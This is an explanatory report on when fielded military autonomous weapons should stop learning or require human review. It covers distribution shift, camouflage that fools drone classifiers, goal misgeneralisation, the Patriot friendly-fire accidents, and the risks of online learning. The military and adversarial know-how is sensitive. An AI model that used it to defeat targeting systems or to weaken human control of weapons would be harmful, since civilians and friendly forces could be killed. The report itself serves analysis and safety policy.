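# Learning and emergent behaviour in fielded military autonomous systems: when to freeze learning and when to require human review

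## How the behaviour of a weapon system can change after it enters service

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross's technical study *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists the kinds that armed forces already own: air defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect a radar. Most of them run on fixed rules. For example, a weapon fires if an object approaches within a certain range of speeds and on a certain path, and it will apply the same rule ten years later unless somebody rewrites the software.

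In a weapon that uses machine learning, a training procedure derives rules from examples instead of programmers writing them. This procedure can run again after fielding, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as making the weapon available for operational use rather than for tests or exercises. Once fielded, the weapon may apply a different rule from the one its testers examined, or apply the same rule to things the examples didn't cover. Someone therefore has to decide whether learning stops before fielding, continues under human review, or continues automatically within limits. The same decision arises for software that supplies information to weapons, such as the software in a microphone network that detects drones.

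### Training, parameters and inference

Some small quadcopters carry a camera, a cheap computer chip, an explosive charge and software that labels vehicles. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Ukrainian add-on modules about the size of a bar of soap. One of them, ZIR, has a pretrained model that identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and it locks on to a target from 1 km away.

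A model in this sense is a very long formula. Numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel go in, and a score for each category comes out, perhaps 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "truck". In between stand the parameters, often millions of them, which set how much each step of the calculation counts. Training means finding good values for them. Engineers feed in a picture that a person has labelled "tank". If the score for "tank" comes out low, the training procedure works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have shrunk the error, and moves it a little that way:

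new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error

Training repeats this step for every picture in the collection, usually going through the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the trained model on pictures they held back. According to CSIS, the Avengers team in Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate collection for this purpose, with tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

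In flight, the drone normally does only inference. It computes scores y = f(x, θ) from a camera frame x and parameters θ, which keep their trained values. A vehicle that scored as a truck last month can score as a tank today because either θ or x has changed. An inspector who looks only for new software will catch only the changes in θ.

### Four sources of changed behaviour

Suppose an operator confirms that a shape under a net was a truck, and the drone's onboard software uses the confirmation as a training label and updates the model's parameters before the next flight. Learning in use, or online learning, is a change to a model's parameters or stored experience that takes place on the system itself during operations. After a week, two drones that left the factory identical may label the same vehicle differently, and neither matches the tested version. The ICRC noted that most civilian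 developers keep training and use separate, because combining them leads to more errors and failures. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, classes learning over time as "internal drift", alongside drift that comes from outside, such as a change in the input data.

Off-board retraining changes the model's parameters, θ, in a laboratory rather than on the drone. People label footage from the front, engineers train a new version of the model on it, and the drones receive that version as an update. The parameters change at a known moment and to the same values on every updated drone, which makes the change far easier to test and reverse. The update can still have unexpected effects, because the parameters used to recognise trucks under netting also help to recognise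 tractors. A version that does better on the trucks may do worse on the tractors, even if the tractor pictures in the training data are unchanged. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army Journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes a wartime case of retraining. In mid-2022 Russian forces adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers worked with remote volunteer engineers to retrain the model on new pictures, and a patch reached the drones within days.

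Before the patch, the drones' software had stopped working well even though it had not changed. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Russian crews have since caused it with paint. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026), from the Radionavigation Lab at the University of Texas at Austin, described Russian military vehicles painted in vivid zebra stripes. The lab's Todd Humphreys explained that the stripes push the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the classifier's training images.

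A system's performance can also change without anyone intending it. The Avengers team trained its early models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, when Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian highways. After the Russian army retreated from the north, columns mostly stopped moving freely, and the team had to use drone footage instead, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The old models became much less useful even though their parameters had not changed. A failing sensor can have the same effect.

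A change in traffic alone can make a drone's target identifications less reliable. Suppose its model flags 90 per cent of military trucks as military, but also flags 2 per cent of civilian trucks. On a supply road with 100 of each, it flags 90 military trucks and 2 civilian ones. On a road out of a town, with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it flags 9 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones. Most of the flags on the second road are wrong, although the model and its error rates are the same on both roads.

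The remaining source of change is interaction with other machines. Suppose ten of these drones are given an extra rule to accept a lower score for "tank" in any area where a neighbour has reported one. The rule looks sensible for any one drone. In a group, however, a single false report lowers the threshold for the other nine. If one of them then reports a tank too, the threshold drops again, and the whole group may converge on a farm shed that nine of the ten would have passed over. This is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a system or group of systems that nobody specified or foresaw from the parts. The ICRC expected it above all from swarms, because each added robot multiplies the possible interactions.

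Emergent behaviour can also arise outside swarms, when one system depends on another. Ukraine's Zvook network of microphones detects low-flying drones and missiles by their sound, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces now keep many radars off until an acoustic alert, to avoid revealing their positions. If Zvook's model fails to recognise the engine sound of a new drone, a radar that could have detected that drone may never come on, even though the radar itself has not changed. Neither CSIS nor anyone else reports such a failure, but this dependence makes it possible.

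### What does not count as learning

Software can respond to events without learning anything. A tracking filter, a standard part of guidance software, predicts where a truck will be in the next camera frame and then combines that prediction with the camera's measurement. If the prediction is 100 m along the road, the measurement is 106 m and the filter gives the difference a weight of one half, the new estimate is 103 m. The estimate changes with every frame but the rule for updating it stays the same, so what engineers established about the rule before the flight still holds afterwards. Hivemind, the American software that lets the V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft fly without GPS over Ukraine, also responds without learning, continually recalculating the aircraft's position from cameras and motion sensors.

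Switching modes is not learning either. When a pilot locks Ukraine's VGI-9 guidance system on to a vehicle, the system takes over the flying and enters a new operating state, but its parameters stay the same. US policy defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects a system's status.

Context is harder to classify. Some models take recent events as part of their input, so their output changes with experience even though θ does not. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which is not about weapons, contrasts this with real learning, in which θ changes. Earlier systems worked on a scientific problem by prompting a frozen language model with its own previous attempts, which improved the prompts but not the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead trained the model on its attempts as it worked, in 50 rounds of 512 attempts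 each, at a cost of about $500. On one graphics-chip programming task, the resulting program ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry. Changing parameters in use is therefore practical, at least with a cloud service to do the computing and a score that can be checked automatically after every attempt, but a drone over a front line has neither.

Whether a vehicle-spotting drone is learning in use depends on whether its memory lasts from one mission to the next. A recogniser that combines the last thirty frames, so that a truck keeps its label while it passes behind trees, is using context, and clearing its memory restores the outputs it would have given at take-off. If the drone keeps that memory between missions and continues adding to it, it is learning from stored experience, even though its parameters have not changed.

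### Frozen, gated and bounded learning

Three terms describe what a force can permit.

- A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters cannot change while the system is in use. The drone takes off with version 14 and lands with version 14.
- Gated learning takes effect only after a human evaluation has approved the result. Footage from today's flights may produce a version 15, but no drone flies with it until somebody has tested it and signed it off.
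- Bounded learning takes effect without case-by-case approval, but only within limits that people approved beforehand. The drone might retune its visual navigation to fresh snow, by no more than a set amount and only until it lands, while the part that labels vehicles stays frozen.

These terms do not match the sources of change neatly. A model can be frozen on every flight and still differ from month to month, because updates arrive between flights. Off-board retraining in a laboratory is gated only if the new model must pass an evaluation before it is fielded. West and colleagues raise this concern about the 2022 camouflage patch, arguing that changes units arrange for themselves may skip quality assurance and could leave different drones with inconsistent configurations. Freezing also does not protect against zebra stripes, because it fixes the model's parameters, θ, but the enemy can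 still alter its inputs, x.

### Which functions could learn

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The same is true of the functions within a single drone. Navigation gets the drone to the right place, sensing turns light or sound into detections, recognition labels those detections, target selection picks the object or group to attack, and engagement is the use of force. The ICRC treats selecting and attacking targets as the critical functions, and a system that performs both without human intervention is an autonomous weapon regardless of how it navigates.

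An error generally does more harm the closer it occurs to the use of force and the fewer people can intervene. If a learning navigation system makes an error on the outbound flight, the usual result is a lost drone. If a recogniser labels a civilian minivan as a military truck on an operator's screen, the operator can still reject the label. If the same label passes directly into target selection, the result is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target.

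The order is only a rough guide, because the functions overlap. In Ukraine, "last-mile navigation" means steering a drone's final approach after an operator has confirmed the target, often beyond the reach of the operator's signal. This is nominally navigation, but if the lock slips from a tank to the car beside it, the drone hits the car. A force that allowed learning "for navigation only" would need to say whether that included the final approach.

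### What fielded systems do now

The most detailed public information comes from Ukraine. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found in early 2025 that most drones with AI did not perform the whole sequence of finding, selecting and engaging a target, and that people still made the engagement decisions. Swarming had not gone beyond small-scale experiments. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built about 2 million drones of all kinds.

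The models on these drones change through off-board retraining. Ukrainian developers favour small models that run on cheap chips, partly because such models are quick to retrain, and CSIS reports that engineers "frequently retrain on updated operational data" to keep up with decoys and camouflage. In 2026 Ukraine began to open its data to allied developers. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* describes a constantly updated platform that holds millions of annotated frames and already supplies the target-detection models in Delta, the Ukrainian battle management system. More than 9,000 drones add footage every day. The bottleneck is apparently processing the footage rather than collecting it; a developer for Ukraine's National Guard called labelling and cleaning it, along with training, the most expensive and time-consuming part.

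Public sources give little more detail than "frequently" about how often the updates come. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates all its stations remotely. The camouflage patch of 2022 took days. West and colleagues want armies to build towards updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, but this figure is a goal and does not describe what any army does now.

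Reports can also credit retraining with gains that came from other changes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained public models on frontline data and put them on drones, raising the odds of a hit three- or fourfold. The CSIS study attributes that gain, from a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent up to 70 to 80 per cent, to autonomous navigation, which keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts its link. Nobody has published comparable figures for a retrained model and the one it replaced.

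No public source from 2025 or 2026 identifies a fielded weapon that learns while in use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that drones with machine learning still depended on people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. West and colleagues call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". CSIS writes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, can let a platform improve with each operation, but adds that AI of this sort on Ukrainian battlefields goes no further for now than basic object recognition and tracking. The passage names no product that retrains itself. An ICRC legal adviser writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that weapons with machine learning can go on learning and change how they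 function over time, but this describes what the technology permits.

The absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it looks. Wood and colleagues point out that much of the design of cutting-edge military systems is secret or only partly public, so outsiders must rely on educated guesses. A drone that adjusted its parameters in flight would look like any other drone on video. Examining a captured one may not reveal this either, because Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to stop the enemy from analysing it. Ukrainian officials declined to discuss the technology in their long-range strike drones with CSIS. The most direct statements about Ukrainian practice date from the first half of 2025 and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

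## How a system misreads its surroundings and repeats an action that no longer fits

When its surroundings change, even a weapon whose learning has been frozen can make a mistake that its testers never saw, and it will usually repeat that mistake.

### From one misreading to the next

In a hypothetical case, an automatic gun guards an ammunition depot against attack drones. Its camera feeds a frozen model that classifies everything that flies past as an attack drone, a bird or a helicopter. The gun works well for months. Then friendly forces start using a new type of winged cargo drone to supply the depot, with one arriving every four minutes, and nobody considers how the gun will classify them.

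The model has no category for cargo drones, so this one has to go somewhere else. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each category and then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of category i = exp(z_i) / sum of exp(z) over all categories

Suppose the cargo drone gets raw scores of 4 for attack drone, 1 for bird and 0 for helicopter. The share for attack drone is about 0.94. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same share, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. An object that fits all three categories badly can therefore still get a share of 0.94 for attack drone if it fits the other two even worse, and the gun will fire at it if its threshold is 0.9.

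The cargo drone falls and disappears from the camera picture, as an attack drone would, and nothing in the gun's inputs distinguishes the two outcomes. The evidence of the mistake is elsewhere, in a missing delivery and in the lost signal of a drone pilot several kilometres away, who probably blames jamming. Four minutes later the next cargo drone arrives. The image is nearly the same and the parameters are identical, so the gun fires again.

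A human gunner might well shoot down the first one too. By the third, most gunners would wonder why these attackers come from the friendly side and never dive, but the gun's software has no way to take those patterns into account.

Test results can hide this kind of failure. The ICRC distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). Suppose the gun misidentified one object in 500 during its trials. Its crew would expect rare, scattered errors, and they would be right about birds and helicopters. But the gun misidentifies nearly every cargo drone, and cargo drones arrive one after another.

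### Confident errors under distribution shift

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one setting will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot be relied on to catch them in time. Several recent experiments show that the drop in accuracy can be large.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran one unchanged classifier on images of military vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It labelled 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second, where the footage was poor, and 88 per cent in the third. The set had only 289 images, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a force that had tested the model on only the first and third videos would have approved one that was wrong more often than right on the second. The researchers also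 added simulated snow, rain, motion blur and black bars to pictures of dogs, which reduced the accuracy of a model that identified breeds from 90 to 38 per cent.

A demining experiment shows how a confidence threshold chosen in one place can become less reliable in another. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of object-detection software to find two types of landmine in pictures taken in Italy, then tested them on pictures taken in the United States. All 35 performed worse on the American pictures. The team had chosen each detector's confidence threshold using the Italian pictures and kept it for the American ones. For YOLOv12-Small, a small, fast model, the share of detections above the threshold that were real mines fell from 92 per cent in Italy to 46 per cent in the United States. The share of mines it found fell from 85 to 40 per cent.

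RF-DETR-Large performed best under the shift. Its overall accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.880 to 0.799, while YOLOv12-Small's fell from 0.908 to 0.470. Anyone choosing between the two on the Italian results alone would have picked YOLOv12-Small. However, RF-DETR-Large has about 15 times as many parameters and ran 18 times more slowly on the same hardware, which is a problem for drones with cheap chips. Size doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy, since larger versions within a family often did no better than smaller ones.

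A measured drop in performance can also come from a faulty test. In the original version of the landmine collection, the labels of the two mine types were swapped in the American pictures. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same predictions, the average score for one family of models rose from 10 to 35 per cent. The corrected score was still poor, but the labelling mistake had caused most of the apparent collapse.

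Even a small change in the surroundings can change a system's input. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project with the US Army Research Laboratory, lists differences in road networks, urban layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the reasons a vehicle detector from one region fails in another. In radar images, a higher viewing angle shortens the shadows that targets cast and may alter the targets' signatures, according to *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). Replacing a sensor can also change the input. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), ordinary background noise recorded with a second microphone formed a separate cluster inside the drone-detection model. The expected effect on performance was small in that case, so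 a visible shift isn't always harmful.

### Shortcuts, decoys and old mission data

Sometimes the fault is already present in training, where it does no damage. Training rewards a model for matching the labels in its pictures, whatever features it uses. Suppose every attack drone in the gun's training footage flew in low over a river, because the front lay there. A model that detected drones flying low over the river would then score nearly as well as one that recognised attack drones, and no test on footage from the same place could distinguish the two models. The model's effective goal would match the designers' intention until friendly drones started using the river. Machine-learning researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

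The evidence for this in military recognition is indirect. Alblas and colleagues found that a general image model separated dog breeds cleanly from their backgrounds but mixed up military vehicles with theirs. They suspect the model's training images showed dogs in many settings and tanks in only a few. They did not test whether this caused the classification errors.

An enemy can also cause the misreading on purpose. Militaries have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases, and *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) adds that generated images of rocket launchers, for example, could mislead an opponent about where they are and how many exist. If a weapon repeats its errors, a decoy can also waste its missiles, because the weapon may fire at the decoy again and again. If the decoy stands next to a house, the strikes may also kill people.

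Disguise can also cause the opposite error, where the system misses a real target. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printed patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats. An attacker with full knowledge of the camera model hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35, but never got it relabelled as something harmless. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, roughly as much as the pattern did in good conditions. The samples are small, but they suggest that a force concerned about disguise should also consider the weather.

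The system also relies on information that crews load before a mission, such as libraries of target signatures, maps of protected sites and codes that identify friendly aircraft. Even a good recogniser will fail if this information is out of date, too general or missing. The gun at the depot might not have fired if somebody had loaded the cargo drone's identification code. This sort of gap contributed to one of the best-documented accidents with an automated weapon.

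### Two Patriot failures

Patriot is an American air defence system whose batteries combine a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In both 1991 and 2003 its software followed rules that programmers had written, and neither version was learning.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to the battery's clock.

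When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should be a moment later and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If it found an object there, it confirmed the detection as a Scud. The prediction depended on the time since the system started, which the clock counted in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remainder, so the computed time lost just under a ten-millionth of a second with every tenth counted. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths and the computed time was 0.3433 seconds short. At the speed GAO used for the Scud, about 2 km per second, this error shifted the gate by 687 m.

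| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target fell outside the gate. Patriot's designers had expected it to fight aircraft in Europe and move every few hours, but in Saudi Arabia the army kept the battery in place and ran it for days against much faster missiles. Because the software discarded everything outside the gate, a misplaced gate produced the same result as an empty sky. The battery could have kept missing Scuds indefinitely without any internal sign of trouble.

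The Patriot project office had evidence of the problem by 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, and they did not work out when the shift would become fatal. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

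On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistakenly shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards the airfield. The battery sent a radio query to check whether the aircraft was friendly but got no answer, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without alerting its crew. A second, unencrypted identification system might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

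The screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They fired at what was actually a Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

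After this accident the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements, but on 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) reports that radar interference had probably produced a false ballistic missile track. An operator who did not know or had forgotten that the system was in automatic fire mode brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile, and the battery fired. It is still unclear why the interceptor hit the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, says instead that the system classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile.

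The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, where a slow response is the main danger. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, most alarms can be false even if the error rate is small. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It recommended more operator control, although the automation had contributed to the interceptions as well as to the friendly-fire deaths.

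### Scharre's argument about operational risk

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may make fewer mistakes in war than people do, but argues that its failures can get worse before they stop. A person who must approve each attack can withhold the next approval once something looks wrong, while an autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody intervenes or it runs out of ammunition.

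A faulty target seeker can do limited harm in a radar-homing missile that flies for four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The same seeker would have far more opportunities to find a wrong target in the Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that searches a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours, though the Harpy can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could hit many. Scharre calls the harm a weapon could do its damage potential, which depends on the warhead, the environment, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the area within reach.

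The problem is worse when weapons share the same software, because a flaw in one is probably present in every weapon of that type, and a whole fleet may fail at once. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

Buying from several suppliers may reduce this problem less than expected. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six test questions on which three independently trained image-and-text models all gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, while making little use of the picture. The paper selected these six because all three models had failed on them, so they show that shared errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

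One reply is that people repeat errors too. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. The Patriot record also weakens the claim about human diversity. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an army briefing, which said that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened. Soldiers who learn the same habit in training can fail in the same way, much as copies of a program can.

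A second reply is that one software update can remove a fault from every copy of a system, whereas no army can retrain all its gunners overnight. The US Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict. The speed of such updates is an advantage, but the correction reached Dhahran fifteen days after the Israeli data, and until then every battery with the old software had the same clock error. A clock error is also simple to fix, while a model that confuses cargo drones with attack drones needs retraining, which may introduce other errors.

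Experts also disagree about whether such failures are inevitable. Scharre draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually fail in unforeseen ways. *Machine Failing* (2024) sets out the opposing view that some organisations manage hazardous technology very well, with the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines as the usual examples. But the navy runs its reactors without an enemy interfering with them, whereas in war an enemy looks for inputs that a weapon will misread.

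On balance, the replies seem to answer a claim Scharre does not make, that autonomous weapons will make more mistakes. They are weaker against his claim about scale, because a shared fault can be corrected across all the systems only after somebody has noticed it.

### Counting the damage before a halt

The gun at the depot shoots down one cargo drone every 4 minutes. Suppose the crew notices at the second one and then needs 20 minutes to halt the gun, because they must check with the cargo unit, reach an officer with the authority to switch it off and get the order through. The number of wrong engagements is roughly

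N ≈ n + T / i

where n is the number that have happened when somebody notices, T is the time from noticing to the halt, and i is the interval between engagements. Here N ≈ 2 + 20/4 = 7. The engagements fall at minutes 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and the last one coincides with the halt, hence "roughly". Ammunition or a preset cap sets an upper limit on N.

| Change to the example | Term it affects | Wrong engagements |
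|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 7 |
| The crew notices at the first wrong engagement | n falls from 2 to 1 | 6 |
| The crew can halt the gun in 8 minutes | T falls from 20 to 8 | 4 |
| The gun must wait 10 minutes between engagements | i rises from 4 to 10 | 4 |
| The gun stops after 3 engagements unless a person renews approval | upper limit on N | 3 |

Noticing the error sooner helps little in this case, because most of the damage happens between noticing and halting. Even with an excellent display, a crew with no quick way to stop the gun could do little to limit the damage. With a stop button within reach, T might shrink to a few seconds, and then n would matter most.

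A drift monitor compares current inputs with a reference. It is meant to reduce n, ideally to zero, so it has to be fast. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that judging such tools by accuracy alone overlooks how long they take to reach a decision. If the gun's monitor needed 10 minutes of footage with cargo drones in it before raising an alert, the gun would already have shot down three, and the crew in the example would have noticed first.

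The total grows with the number of guns running the same model. Ten guns would shoot down about 70 cargo drones if each faced the same traffic and each crew had to discover the problem for itself. If the crews pooled their reports and the guns fired at staggered times, the second wrong engagement across all ten guns would come within the first minute, and one order would halt them all 20 minutes later. They would still shoot down about 2 + 20 × 10/4 = 52 drones. Fielding a new model on one gun first would reduce the total far more than pooling reports.

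Every entry in the table has a drawback. A gun that waits 10 minutes between shots, or stops after three, will let some real attack drones through, and a Patriot battery on standby does not intercept missiles. The choice is harder for a weapon out of radio contact, because nobody can shorten T after launch. The Pentagon faced this choice with LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that was designed to search 62 square miles for missile launchers but was never fielded. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but defence leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to attack.

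## What learning in the field adds, and how unplanned behaviour arises

If the gun at the ammunition depot could learn in use, it might stop firing at cargo drones after the first few, or it might classify them as attackers with higher confidence. The outcome depends on which classification its software treats as correct after each shot.

### One learning cycle

A learning cycle on a machine has four steps. The gun's camera records a frame. The software obtains a label for that frame, or guesses one. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the same frame would score closer to the label, and the adjusted model classifies the next object. The rule is the same as in ordinary training, but it runs on the weapon, on one frame or a small batch at a time:

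θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L( f(x, θ_old), ỹ )

Here x is the frame, θ_old stands for the parameters before the update, and f(x, θ_old) gives the model's scores for the frame. The label is ỹ, where the tilde marks that it may be wrong. The loss L measures how far the scores are from the label, and ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter. The step size η sets how far one observation can move the model.

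This rule does not check whether ỹ is true. The cargo drone's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for attack drone, bird and helicopter gave attack drone a share of 0.936. For simplicity, this example treats the three raw scores as the parameters and sets η to 1. With the usual loss, each raw score then moves by the difference between its label (1 or 0) and its share. If the software takes the model's top answer as the label, the attack score rises by 0.064, the other two fall slightly, and the next identical cargo drone gets an attack-drone share of 0.942. If a person had labelled the frame as anything other than an attack drone, the attack score would have fallen by 0.936, so one true label could undo the updates from more than a dozen wrong guesses.

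In combat, the system often never gets that true label. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a hotel robot that asks an unfamiliar guest for his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him. An unfamiliar aircraft won't reliably identify itself, and if it crashes behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to inspect it. The crew could supply labels, but they may not know what the aircraft was either, and the missing delivery that would tell them is noticed hours later by another unit.

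Other functions get better feedback. A robot's motors register within seconds how hard a patch of ground was to cross, and a radio can check whether a message got through. Most of the measured gains from learning come from functions like these.

### Measured gains

*Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for robots to label terrain from signals they record while crossing it. The robot first spends five minutes on smooth ground. Software then scores each new stretch between 0 and 1 by comparing the robot's motor and motion-sensor signals with those from the smooth ground. A model learns to predict that score from camera images of the ground ahead. The team collected about 50,000 images of 11 terrains with a four-legged robot, Spot, and a wheeled one, Husky.

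In one test area, Spot's planned routes took 7.02 units of effort, a measure based on motor current and distance, against 10.02 for the straight line. A model trained on all the terrains together scored 7.09, so learning them one after another did not make the routes worse there. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a full-sized vehicle, also using online terrain learning, drove itself 5.5 km across country at an average of 27 km/h. That method assumes that any ground the vehicle has driven over is passable, which may not hold once the vehicle gets stuck.

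Learning can also compensate for poor images. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested image classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather. A frozen model got 55.8 per cent wrong, compared with 36.1 per cent for one that kept adjusting itself without true labels.

Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, simulated a drone radio that avoids jamming by hopping between 16 channels and learns from which hops succeed. It learned to hop so unpredictably that a jammer trying to guess its next channel gained no advantage. The simulated radar in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) also learns as it operates, updating its strategy every round from the measured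 signal-to-interference ratio.

None of these experiments involved camouflage or decoys. The case for learning in the field is therefore strongest for navigation and communications, and much less certain for identifying objects.

### Forgetting

A neural network normally stores old and new skills in the same parameters, so an update for gravel can damage what the model had learned about grass. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hindel's team prevents it by storing a small sample of old image features and training on them again alongside the new ones. When they removed this replay to measure the forgetting, the terrain map's score for overlap with a hand-labelled map fell from 37.2 to 10.1 out of 100.

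Replay needs careful tuning. The team's full method, with one further improvement, scored 39.4 when it stored 200 old features and replayed them at every update. Replaying only at every tenth update cut the score to 18.4. Storing 2,000 features instead of 200 cut it to 32.2, perhaps because so much old material interfered with learning new terrain.

Forgetting may become visible only when conditions return to normal. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from a person's demonstrations. Its performance could suffer when a disturbance such as darkness began, and again when it ended. Similarly, a recogniser that had adapted to snow could do worse in spring than one that had never adapted.

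### Errors that feed themselves

When a model trains on its own labels, a small bias can grow. Suppose the depot gun's model labels frames "attack drone" slightly too often. It then trains on too many frames with that label, which makes it use the label even more. Eventually it may assign nearly everything to a few categories, a failure known as collapse.

The step size makes a large difference. Amar and Lindenbaum tested TENT, a method that adjusts a model to make its own answers more confident. With a well-chosen step size, TENT misclassified 67.5 per cent of the damaged pictures. With a step 600 times larger, it misclassified 95.9 per cent of them, and afterwards it also misclassified 99.6 per cent of undamaged pictures.

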